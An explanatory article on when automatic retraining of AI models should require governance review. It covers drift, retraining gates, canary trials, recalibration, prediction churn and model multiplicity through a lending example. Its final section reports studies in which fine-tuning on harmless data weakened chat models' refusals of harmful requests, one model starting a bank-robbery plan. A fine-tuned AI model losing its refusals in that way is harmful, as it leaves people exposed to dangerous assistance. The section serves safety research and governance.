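# When should automatic retraining of an AI model require governance review?

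## What happens when a deployed model retrains automatically?

Automatic retraining means that software refits a machine-learning model on new data, on a schedule or after some warning sign, without a person deciding each time. Companies use it where what they predict keeps changing, as with demand, fraud or credit risk. In many set-ups the software also tests and deploys the new version, so a version that no person has examined can go live.

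A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it learns from data during training. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these numbers to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Hyperparameters are settings that a person or a search program chooses before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or the depth of a decision tree. A decision threshold is a cut-off outside the model that turns its score into an action.

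Suppose a lender receives 100,000 loan applications a month. Its model uses each applicant's income, debts and payment history to score how likely they are to repay, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. Once a month, software refits the model on more recent loans. A refit changes who gets a loan even if the cut-off stays the same, and moving the cut-off does so without changing any of the model's parameters. The lender needs to decide which of these updates should wait for a person to review them.

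The example is modest by industry standards. Upstart, an American lending marketplace, reported 428,056 loans in the third quarter of 2025 and says it fully automates more than 90% of its loans. Its conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6% that quarter, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*. The company said the model had tightened credit in response to risk signals, and that model design and sampling variance played some part. This explanation describes a model reacting to its inputs rather than retraining, but the drop gives a sense of scale. An equal drop in the approval rate at the example lender would mean 3,300 fewer approvals a month.

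### Why a working model goes stale

A deployed model's parameters stay fixed between trainings while new data arrive. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) defines "learning debt" as the gap between the deployed model and a hypothetical one that took in every observation as it came. One example in the article is a travel forecast that assumes 60% of eventual bookings are in by 30 days before arrival. When travellers start booking later and the true figure drops to 40%, the forecast becomes wrong even though all the software is working as designed.

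Such change is called drift, and it has two main kinds. If X is what the lender knows about an applicant and Y is whether the applicant repays, covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the lender advertises to students and the mix of applicants gets younger, but a given applicant is as likely to repay as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) itself. For example, interest rates rise, and people with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers default more often. Afdideh and colleagues note that software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, whereas dealing with concept drift typically takes labelled data, meaning cases whose outcomes are known. Lenders get these labels slowly. If this lender counts a loan as good after twelve months of payments, it will receive another 1.2 million applications before it can label a given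 month's loans.

Faulty data can look much like drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes drift from data corruption, an upstream fault that alters the recorded inputs. For example, a feed might start sending annual income in the monthly income column. The observed input distribution, P(X), changes, but the relationship the model should capture does not, so retraining on the bad data makes the model worse. An alarm that tracks only the error rate cannot tell corruption from drift.

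### One update, from trigger to rollback

Suppose the lender's next refit is due on 1 June. A schedule like this is the simplest trigger. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production, lists four more: a person starting the run by hand, the arrival of new training data, a drop in measured performance, and a marked change in the distribution of inputs. DataRobot's *Retraining*, the manual page for a commercial modelling platform, describes menu settings that let a user trigger retraining on a schedule, anywhere from daily to quarterly, or when the model's accuracy or drift status changes, for instance from green to yellow.

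Katz would drop calendar schedules and retrain when

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

where P(shift) is the probability that the world has really changed, churn cost is the price of retraining needlessly (engineers' time, computing, the risk of a worse model) and bias cost is the price of leaving a stale model in service. If churn costs about $1,000 and staleness $500 a day, retraining pays once the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. The rule leaves a written reason for every run, which is useful to an auditor. It prices only what the lender chooses to put into it, though, and the loss to a creditworthy applicant whom the model wrongly refuses is easy to leave out. (Some advertising and recommendation systems update on every batch of data, and there the question of when to retrain more or less dissolves.)

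Once the run starts, the software makes a fixed copy of the training data, called a snapshot, and checks it. In Google Cloud's design, a missing column or an unexpected value stops the run so that data scientists can investigate, while a significant change in the data's statistics is treated as a reason to retrain. A faulty feed also changes the statistics, so corrupted data can pass this check. Sadeghian and colleagues use stricter software, which checks for features that freeze at one value or move more than three standard deviations from their historical values. It retrains only if a detector has confirmed drift, outcomes are known for at least 70% of the training window, and the current model has measurably lost accuracy. If there is drift but the other conditions are not met, the software alerts a person and keeps the current model running.

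"Retraining" can refer to several different processes. DataRobot lets users refit the current design with the same hyperparameters, have the software retune the hyperparameters, or have it search for a new model altogether, which the company recommends. We assume the lender uses the simplest kind of retraining, which keeps the same design and settings and changes only the parameters.

The retraining run produces a candidate model, which must pass a set of automated tests, called an automated gate, before going any further. In Google Cloud's version, the software measures the candidate on a test dataset, compares it with the current model, checks whether its performance is consistent across segments such as regions, and confirms that it works with the serving system.

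Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a gate as a procedure that estimates, from a finite sample, whether a system meets its stated thresholds. The gate is sound at level δ if the chance of accepting a system that fails them is at most δ. With δ at 5%, a gate working as intended may accept up to one in twenty inadequate candidates. The guarantee also covers only the stated thresholds. If the lender's list includes overall accuracy but not the approval rate for applicants under 25, a candidate that refuses twice as many of them can pass.

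The retrained model, or candidate, then usually goes through a trial alongside the current version. In a shadow trial, both versions score every application, but the lender acts only on the current version's scores. In a canary deployment, the candidate makes real decisions, at first for a small share of cases. Sadeghian and colleagues send 20% of cases to the candidate, then all of them, with the old model on standby. They promote the candidate only if, among the cases where exactly one version was right, it was right sufficiently more often than the old model.

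Their results on 13 data streams were mixed. On streams where they knew when drift began, their full design retrained prematurely only an eighth to a third as often as a policy of retraining at every alarm. But when the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for a single wrong prediction, removing the canary trial improved the net score (correct predictions minus penalties for acting) on 11 of the 13 streams. This is probably because a stale model keeps making decisions while the trial runs. The experiments penalized all wrong predictions equally, so they are a poor guide to cases where some errors do much more harm than others.

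A lender could not run this trial as designed. By the time the June loans have a year of repayment data, about a dozen newer versions will have come up for promotion. In Sadeghian and colleagues' design, a canary fails if outcomes take too long to arrive, and the old model is restored. So the lender has to judge the June candidate on measures available sooner: approval rates, the spread of scores, early missed payments, and how often the two versions give different results for the same applicant.

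Promotion is the step at which the candidate replaces the version in use. In Google Cloud's first level of automation, no person takes that step. The team deploys a whole training pipeline, which then repeatedly trains, validates and deploys models. People get involved again when the pipeline itself changes. At the next level, reviewers approve new code before it reaches a pre-production environment, and someone deploys it to production by hand. A small edit to the pipeline can therefore get more human attention than a new model whose parameters have all changed.

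After a model is promoted, the software tracks its inputs and scores, and outcomes as they arrive. A bad reading may trigger another retraining or a rollback to an earlier version. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, shows that a rollback requires the matching feature definitions and calibration state as well as the old model file. A rollback does not change decisions already made. At the example lender, a faulty model would make about 33,000 decisions in ten days, and people it refused may by then have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms.

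### Who reviews a model

Bank supervisors have set out the roles in most detail. *Guideline E-23* (2025), which Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply from May 2027, distinguishes the developer who builds a model from the reviewer who examines its soundness, inputs and performance. An approver, often a committee, can authorize the model's use, typically after considering the reviewer's findings. An owner coordinates the work and may also be the developer. At the example lender, the developer would be the data science team, the reviewer would be a separate validation group, and the approver would be a risk committee or named executive. Under the guideline, riskier models should need more senior approval.

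A reviewer's work is valuable when it provides what American regulators call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies, defines this as critical analysis by objective experts who have the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get something changed. The agencies warn of misaligned incentives between development and validation groups, but hold that the rigour of a review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The guidance is not enforceable. It generally places validation before a model's first use and lets the timing of later validation depend on factors such as how often and how much the model changes, so it is unclear how it applies to a monthly refit.

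An automated gate does not provide this kind of challenge. The team that built the model often writes the gate's tests too, and the gate can reject a retrained model only for reasons that someone has coded into it.

### Permission to train and permission to promote

The lender could require a person at several points in the June update.

| Point in the pipeline | What the person decides | What there is to examine |
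|---|---|---|
| Before training | Whether the run may start | The trigger and the data snapshot |
| After the gate | Whether the candidate may make live decisions in a trial | Test results and a comparison with the current version |
| Before promotion | Whether the candidate replaces the current version | The trial results as well |
| After a rollback | Whether automatic retraining may resume | The failure and its cause |

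Published designs differ on when approval happens. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for detecting fraud in business deposits at banks, puts it before training. Monitoring software raises an alert when, for instance, a 30-day average of the model's performance falls more than 5% below its baseline. Once stakeholders approve, the pipeline retrains, tunes and tests the model. In *Phorecaster365*, approval comes after training. A scheduled or triggered run "creates a candidate, not an automatic replacement", and the organisation records who approved the promotion. By default, DataRobot adds a retrained model to a list of challengers to the current one. Users can instead have the software request a replacement immediately, in which case the deployment's approval policy determines whether a reviewer has to agree.

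If the lender can require only one human decision per update, promotion is a better place for it than the start of training. Before training there is no candidate model, so the approver cannot know whom it would refuse. Training alone also changes no applicant's outcome. There are still good reasons to review the snapshot before training, since the reviewer may catch a broken feed or personal data that the lender has no right to use for this purpose. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on an EU-hosted site, urges extra care with fully automated retraining and deployment for systems that process personal data.

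A month-long canary trial that sends 20% of applications to the new version would give 20,000 applicants a decision from a model still awaiting sign-off. For those applicants, the new version has in effect already been promoted, so the lender would have to get sign-off before the canary begins or run the trial in shadow, where the new version's outputs don't affect decisions.

Waiting for approval can also leave a retrained model out of date. If the risk committee meets quarterly and the software produces a candidate every month, newer candidates will supersede two out of every three before the committee votes.

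## Where does tuning end and retraining begin?

When the lender's data scientists report that they have "tuned the model", they could mean that they moved the approval cut-off, recalibrated the model, searched for better hyperparameters, or fine-tuned the model. Recalibration rescales the model's probabilities to match the repayment rates the lender sees. Fine-tuning trains the model further from its current parameters, usually on a smaller or more specialised dataset. Unlike a new cut-off, fine-tuning or a hyperparameter search can replace every parameter in the model.

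A hyperparameter search is more than a minor adjustment, because the usual way to judge a setting is to train a model with it. If the lender tries 50 combinations of settings and tests each on five splits of its data, the software fits 250 models before it fits the one that will score applicants. Such a search is a bigger change than the lender's monthly refit, which keeps the old settings.

"Fine-tuning" is the vaguest of these terms. Afdideh and colleagues write that people use it for updating all of a model's parameters, for updating some layers while freezing the rest, and for training a small add-on. They also write that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may, depending on the context, take on a provider's obligations under the EU AI Act, which contains no technical definition of fine-tuning. A change log that names what changed is more useful than one that records only that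 someone "tuned" the model.

### A ladder of updates for a scoring model

Updates to a statistical model range from very slight to a complete replacement. The steps are easiest to see in logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each of an applicant's features by a coefficient, adds up the results and a constant called the intercept, and converts the total, z, into a probability p:

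logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = z

Suppose the lender's current model is z = 1 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. Ana earns $60,000 and owes $20,000, so her z is 2 and her estimated chance of repaying is 88%. Ben earns $40,000 and owes $5,000, so his z is 2.5 and his estimated chance of repaying is 92%. The cut-off is 90%, so the lender approves Ben and refuses Ana.

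In the table, x₁ to xₖ are the applicant's features.

| Update | New formula or procedure | Numbers estimated | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cut-off | Approve if p > c, with a new c | None | Every score |
| New intercept | logit(p) = a + z | 1 | The order of applicants and the distances between their z values |
| Logistic recalibration | logit(p) = a + bz | 2 | The order of applicants, if b > 0 |
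| Re-estimated coefficients | logit(p) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ | k + 1 | The features and the form of the model |
| Refit with the same recipe | The whole training procedure, run on new data | All parameters | Code, candidate features, label definition, objective, hyperparameters |
| New features, labels or objective | A changed training procedure | All parameters | Usually the model type |
| New model type | For example, boosted trees instead of logistic regression | All parameters | Perhaps only the purpose |

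Recalibration keeps applicants in the same order because a + bz rises whenever z rises, provided b is above zero. It can still change who gets a loan. The lender approves an applicant when a + bz > logit(c), which is the same as

z > (logit(c) − a) / b

so, as far as approvals go, recalibrating is equivalent to moving the cut-off on the old model. If a = −0.5 and b = 1, keeping the 90% cut-off has the same effect as raising the old one to 93.7%, and the lender refuses Ben as well as Ana. If a = 0.5, it approves both. No recalibration with b above zero can lead it to approve Ana and refuse Ben. The difference between recalibrating and moving the cut-off matters only if the lender also uses the probabilities for something else, such as setting interest rates.

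A refit can reverse the lender's decisions on the two applicants. Suppose income matters a little more and debt matters less in newer loans, and the refitted model is z = 0.06 × income − 0.05 × debt. Ana's chance is now 93% and Ben's is just under 90%, so the lender approves Ana and refuses Ben. It still approves one of the two, so a check on the approval rate would show no change.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* notes that giving a patient survival model a new intercept doesn't change how patients rank, which may be less confusing for users. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when one formula applies to everyone. If the lender fits a separate intercept for each region, applicants from different regions can change places. Flexible recalibration, which replaces the straight line a + bz with a curve, preserves the ranking only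 if the curve always rises.

The guarantee that recalibration preserves the order of scores can also fail when there are more than two outcomes, such as repaid on time, repaid late and defaulted. In the case study in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, each recalibrated score combines both old scores, so the order can change. Recalibrating that model is also nearly as large an update as refitting it, since it means estimating six numbers instead of eight.

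Some updates fall between recalibration and re-estimation. Feng, in *Updating risk prediction models*, a university lecture, describes keeping the old score and adding corrections for a few features whose effects may have changed:

logit(p) = a + bz + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂

This works even for a black-box model, because the team needs only the old model's output and the applicant's features. The team could truthfully report that it had not changed the original model, but Ana and Ben could still trade places, since the corrections depend on income and debt separately. Other kinds of model also allow updates that fall between tuning and retraining. In a decision tree, a team can keep the branches and re-estimate only the value at the end of each one, and in a neural network it can retrain only the last layer.

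For logistic regression with a fixed list of features, re-estimating the coefficients is the same as refitting with the same recipe. The two differ when the recipe leaves some choices to the software, such as which features to keep or where a tree should branch. A refit may then drop a feature that reviewers had relied on, even though nobody edited any code. The recipe can also include smaller models that prepare the data. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of COVID-19 patients in New York, mentions that the models that fill in missing values may also need updating.

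The effect of a new label definition is easy to underestimate. If the lender starts counting a loan as good after six months of payments instead of twelve, a score of 90% refers to the chance of six months of payments, and the old cut-off no longer corresponds to the same risk.

### Choosing the smallest update that works

A bigger update can make a model's predictions worse. Re-estimating many numbers from few cases may cause overfitting, meaning that the model picks up accidents of the sample that don't hold for new cases. Simple updating is often enough when the new data differ little from the old, according to a review, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*. Medical statisticians, who may have only a few hundred new patients to work with, have developed tests for deciding how extensive an update to make.

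Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, compare a fully re-estimated model with simpler ones in a fixed order. They use the likelihood ratio statistic,

2 × (log-likelihood of the re-estimated model − log-likelihood of the simpler model)

which is large when re-estimation fits the new data much better. The procedure has three steps:

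1. Compare the re-estimated model with the original. If the difference is not statistically significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the recalibrated model. If the difference is not significant, adopt the recalibrated model. If it is, adopt the re-estimated one.

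The fixed order keeps the chance of updating a model that needs no update close to a chosen level, here 5%. In simulations, the actual rate was 7–8% with five outcome events (such as deaths) per coefficient and 5–6% with twenty.

The procedure was tried on three models, one of which predicted whether a prostate cancer was indolent, meaning unlikely to do harm. In the original data, 20% of 409 patients had indolent cancers, compared with 49% of 278 men from a screening programme. The old model's probabilities were far too low for the screened men, although it weighted the predictors about right on average. The procedure selected an update that raised the intercept by 2.58, which turns an estimate of 10% into 59%, whereas full re-estimation would have overfitted.

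Another model predicted death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. The death rate was 34% among the 822 new patients, compared with 24% in the original data, but the intercept hardly needed correcting because the predictors accounted for the difference. The procedure still selected full re-estimation because the effects of individual predictors had changed.

The remaining model, for serious bacterial infections in feverish children, already worked well. With 2,019 new patients, all three tests were significant, so the procedure again selected full re-estimation. But the c statistic (the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a child with such an infection than to one without) rose only from 0.76 to 0.77. In small samples of the same children, the procedure kept the original model 65% of the time. The "smallest sufficient" update therefore depends partly on how much data the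 team has. With repayment records for many thousands of loans, the lender would probably get full re-estimation nearly every time, whatever the practical gain. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* similarly criticises such tests for detecting statistical rather than clinical significance and for not establishing whether the chosen update restores enough performance.

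With too little data, the procedure can also pick too large an update. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, applied it every quarter from 2010 to 2015 to a model of one-year survival after lung transplants in the United States. Each update used only the latest quarter's data, which averaged 456 patients and 60 deaths. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

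| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated per update | Brier score | c statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| New intercept every quarter | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Logistic recalibration every quarter | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Closed testing procedure | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 |
| Full refit every quarter | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |

Fitting 15 numbers to about 60 deaths did not improve the Brier score over leaving the model alone, and it ranked patients less accurately. The closed testing procedure updated the model in 12 of the 24 quarters, and five of those times it chose a full refit. When Schnellinger and colleagues based each refit on the latest eight quarters instead of one, the refit's Brier score improved to 0.113, the same as recalibration's. Recalibration probably did well because the death rate had fallen from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2%, the kind of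 change a new intercept corrects.

The likelihood ratio test suits logistic regression, but Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, use a test that also works for other models. Feng explains that a team measures how much worse each simpler update predicts than the most extensive one, such as a new model, and picks the simplest that is not significantly worse. In the lecture's example, adjusting the baseline risk is significantly worse than fitting a new model, but shifting and scaling the scores is not, so the team would shift and scale. With a small sample, the test tends to favour simpler updates because real differences are harder to detect.

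Davis and colleagues trained three random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013, then followed them through 2023, covering 1.7 million operations in all. Whenever a detector found that calibration had worsened, they used a test to choose between keeping the model and three kinds of recalibration: a new intercept, a straight line or a flexible curve. Over ten years the model for deaths needed two recalibrations, the one for pneumonia four and the one for readmissions six. Monthly refitting would have produced 120 new models in the same period. The study did not include refitting as an option, so it does not show whether refitting would have done better. Updates chosen for overall calibration sometimes widened performance gaps between groups of patients.

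### A ladder for language models

Language models have a similar ladder, although its lowest steps don't change the model. Suppose the lender uses a language model to draft letters explaining its refusals.

| Update | What changes | Typical data | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions sent with each request | None, or a few examples | All weights |
| Retrieval sources | The documents that software looks up and adds to the request | A document collection | All weights |
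| Adapter | A small set of added weights | A small labelled dataset | The base model's weights |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights | Labelled examples, or prompts with model answers | The architecture |
| Reinforcement learning | Some or all weights, adjusted to earn rewards | People's rankings of answers, or tasks that software can mark | The architecture |
| Continued pretraining | Some or all weights | Unlabelled text, often from one field | Usually the architecture |
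| New base model | The whole model | A new, very large training set | At most the prompts, documents and tests around it |

A prompt can be a one-time request from a user or a permanent part of the product. Afdideh and colleagues treat an update to a production prompt or a maintained document collection as a change to the system, even though the model's weights stay the same. If the lender replaces the policy documents on which its letters are based, every later letter may differ.

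The steps overlap because "adapter" refers to where the new weights sit and "reinforcement learning" to how training adjusts them, so a team can use reinforcement learning to train an adapter. Some techniques have no obvious place on the ladder, such as knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights to change particular facts it has learned, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. Both can change behaviour substantially with very little computing, which is one objection to the EU's compute-based threshold for modified models.

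In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) turn part of this ladder into a rule. Their tool scans code for security flaws and uses a small language model to explain them in Indonesian. To improve the explanations, a team would first try changing the prompt, then the evidence the model receives, then an adapter, and finally the weights themselves. It could move to the next step only after measuring the current one and finding it insufficient, and a person would have to approve every change before it reached users. They have not yet run the full process.

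The researchers tested a shorter prompt, the easiest kind of change to make. The share of explanations that cited only code that was in the evidence rose from 56% to 72%, though this could have been chance, and part of the rise came from explanations that cited nothing. Advice on fixing the flaws got worse in 12 of 80 cases and better in none, so they rejected the prompt.

### Forty-eight techniques on six dimensions

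Because techniques overlap in this way, Afdideh and colleagues classify them on six dimensions instead of ranking them on a single scale. Their August 2026 taxonomy covers 48 techniques and describes each by its mechanism (what changes), goal, data requirements, persistence (how long the change lasts), scope (how much of the model it affects) and model type.

On these dimensions, retraining and full fine-tuning look much alike, since both make lasting parameter updates that affect the whole model. Retraining aims to repair drift and uses data that arrives in batches over time, while full fine-tuning aims to specialise the model in a task and uses a large labelled set. Someone who had only the finished model file might be unable to tell which process produced it. Calibration also updates parameters, but only in a separate module that a team can remove without changing the base model.

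An update's persistence category depends partly on what triggered it. If the lender's refit runs on 1 June because it was due, it counts as "scheduled permanent". If an unexpected alarm triggers the same refit on the same data, it counts as "ad hoc permanent", a category that may call for independent validation, even though the new model could be identical.

The taxonomy is meant for describing changes. Afdideh and colleagues say explicitly that whether a regulator or reviewer has to look at a change depends on the system's purpose, its risks, the effect of the change and the rules that apply, not on the type of technique alone. Their entries describe typical profiles, so a team should classify what it actually did.

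Two of the gaps would matter to the lender. The taxonomy leaves out rules applied after the model produces its output, so it has no entry for moving the approval cut-off. It also doesn't record a new training objective under mechanism, because the software still updates parameters in the usual way. Afdideh and colleagues consider a new objective highly consequential, but they record it through the goal and data dimensions and separate documentation.

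### Which lines are sharp

The lender can check whether the weights changed by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents, for the old and new model files. Model names are less reliable. The "cyber" version of Ghifiardi and Rachman's model turned out to be the general model with a different prompt and settings, and the two gave identical outputs to the same requests. In the same project, the serving software switched two models to new weight files in the middle of a test, without any action by an operator.

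It is less clear what a changed file means for applicants, and this depends partly on how the team stores the model's numbers. In the brain injury example, logistic recalibration multiplied every coefficient by 1.25. Comparing the files would show that every coefficient had changed, although the patients stayed in the same order. If the team had instead saved a and b in a separate file, the original model file would be unchanged, but the recalibrated predictions would be the same.

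If the lender keeps a versioned record of its code, features, label definition, objective and hyperparameters, it can also check whether the recipe changed. This is harder when the recipe includes a search. For example, DataRobot's broadest retraining option could replace a logistic regression with boosted trees while the written recipe stayed the same. The lender can catch this by comparing the finished models' types, features and settings as well as the code that produced them.

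The lender can also score the same 10,000 past applications with both versions of the model and count the pairs of applicants whose order reverses. Recalibration with a single formula and b above zero should reverse none, but the monthly refit will almost certainly reverse some, even when its recipe has not changed.

Other distinctions are conventions. Whether a full update of the weights counts as retraining or fine-tuning depends largely on why the team did it, and whether a refit is scheduled or ad hoc depends on what triggered it. A policy that required sign-off for "retraining" but not for "fine-tuning" could treat two identical models differently.

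## Do small technical changes have small effects?

Exempting "minor" updates from review means assuming that a small technical change has a small effect on the people a model scores. But accuracy is an average over all applicants, so it can stay the same while thousands of individual decisions change. At the example lender, this could happen with the obvious candidate for an exemption, a monthly refit that is as accurate as the version it replaces.

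### The arithmetic of churn

Prediction churn is the share of cases on which two versions of a model give different outputs. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the measure to describe a nuisance with repeated releases. Each new version brings some improvements, along with many changes that cancel each other out.

Suppose the lender's old and new versions are each right about 90% of applicants, where being right means approving someone who would repay or refusing someone who would not. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the versions disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. It follows that

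churn = old version's error rate + new version's error rate − 2 × share of cases both get wrong

| Share of applicants both versions get wrong | Churn | Changed decisions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 18% | 18,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 10,000 |
| 9% | 2% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0% | 0 |

If the two versions' errors are independent, both are wrong in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases, and churn is 18%. If they never make the same mistake, churn reaches its maximum of 20%. The new version then corrects 10,000 of the old one's mistakes and makes 10,000 new ones. Accuracy is 90% in every row, so it can't tell the lender which row it is in. (In practice the lender couldn't even confirm the 90%, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

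A small gain in accuracy can come with few or many changed predictions. *Launch and Iterate* gives an example in which a model that is 90% accurate is replaced by one that is 91% accurate. Churn, the share of predictions that change, can then be anywhere from 1% to 19%, and higher churn makes it harder to tell whether the update helped. At 1%, every change is an improvement, and a team could establish that the new model is better by checking the true outcomes of 10 changed cases. At 19%, only 10 in every 19 changes are improvements, and the team would need to check almost 1,000 changed cases.

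### How much churn do refits cause?

Real versions of a model tend to share many of their errors because they learn from overlapping data. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, measured churn on lending data. They imitated a small update by comparing a neural network trained on a random 95% of a dataset with one trained on all of it. For a large update, they trained the first network on half the data. On a credit dataset, churn was 2.9% for the small update and 5.0% for the large one. On a much larger set of US mortgage records, it was 0.7% and 4.2%. The AUC (another name for the c statistic) stayed at about 0.89 throughout.

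At the example lender, these rates would mean between 700 and 5,000 changed decisions a month. Churn also depends on the type of model. A network designed to estimate its own uncertainty had 12% churn on the mortgage data after the large update, nearly three times as much as the standard network.

Small datasets can produce much more churn. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained networks to classify molecules and materials on nine benchmarks. They trained each network ten times, using a different random resample of the same training data each time, and compared the resulting versions in pairs. On average, depending on the benchmark, two versions of a network differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but gave different predictions for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases.

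The training sets had between 304 and 4,658 examples, and each resample left out more than a third of them. A lender with hundreds of thousands of loans would probably see less churn, although more data didn't reliably reduce churn in these experiments. The largest of the nine datasets still had 15.2% churn.

Teams can reduce churn by changing how they train. Prastalo and Jablonka averaged the predictions of five networks, each trained on a different resample of the data, and cut churn by 40–54% without losing accuracy. Cormier and colleagues adjusted the new model's training labels towards the old model's predictions, which reduced churn in all nine experiments, typically by about 20%. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) reduced churn by 35% by training two networks to learn from each other's predictions as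 well as from the data.

Low churn is not always desirable, though. After real drift, a good refit should change many decisions, and pulling the new model towards the old one would preserve some of the old model's mistakes. The lender needs to find out how many decisions changed and why.

### Why equally good models disagree

Churn can occur even when the data haven't changed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out test data. Something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines a neural network's starting parameters, may determine which one it returns.

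Researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. All the copies were about 76% accurate on the standard test, and their accuracy typically varied by a tenth of a percentage point. But on average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the images. On a harder set of photographs, which showed familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%.

Some of these differences could affect how a model treats particular groups. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. In another experiment, they fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies did about equally well on the main test but differed widely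 in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Retraining with the same data, code and hyperparameters can produce a model that passes the same tests but treats some people differently. An automated gate that uses only a standard test set would miss this difference. An ordinary logistic regression largely avoids this problem because it normally has one best fit for a given dataset, although that fit can still change when the data change.

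Model multiplicity is the existence of many equally good models that disagree about individuals. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that some patients' medical predictions depend on a random seed rather than any meaningful pattern in the data. Less accurate models can disagree more often, as the churn formula also implies. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that companies measure how often equally accurate models disagree about the same person, and links this to the EU AI Act's provisions on accuracy.

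The problem's severity varies in practice. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied predictions of whether people leaving prison in Catalonia would return within five years. They built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The models weighted the inmates' characteristics quite differently, but two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

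That is much better than the worst case. A related set of models in the study was right about 65% of the time, and by Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models with that accuracy could agree on as few as 54% of predictions. The real models mostly made the same errors, and they disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off. This may be partly because Singh and Castillo constrained every model so that a worse record could never lower someone's risk score. A lender might get steadier decisions by imposing a similar constraint, for example that more debt can never improve an applicant's score.

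### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Training a language model for one purpose can also change unrelated behaviour. Qi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned each model for one pass through public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers (Alpaca and Dolly). They then sent the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst grade.

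| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The fine-tuned models remained competent at ordinary tasks, so they would have passed a gate that tested only those tasks. Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples processed before each adjustment) generally did more damage. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, and the rate stayed well above the original 5.5%.

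These models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from five families, using only harmless data. In 84 versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The type of training data mattered a great deal. Cao and colleagues made most of these versions by training a small adapter on 1,600 examples. Adapters trained on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases (seven models with three random seeds each), by a median of 22 points. Adapters trained on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals alone. For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It started to write a plan after training on Alpaca, but still refused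 after training on maths.

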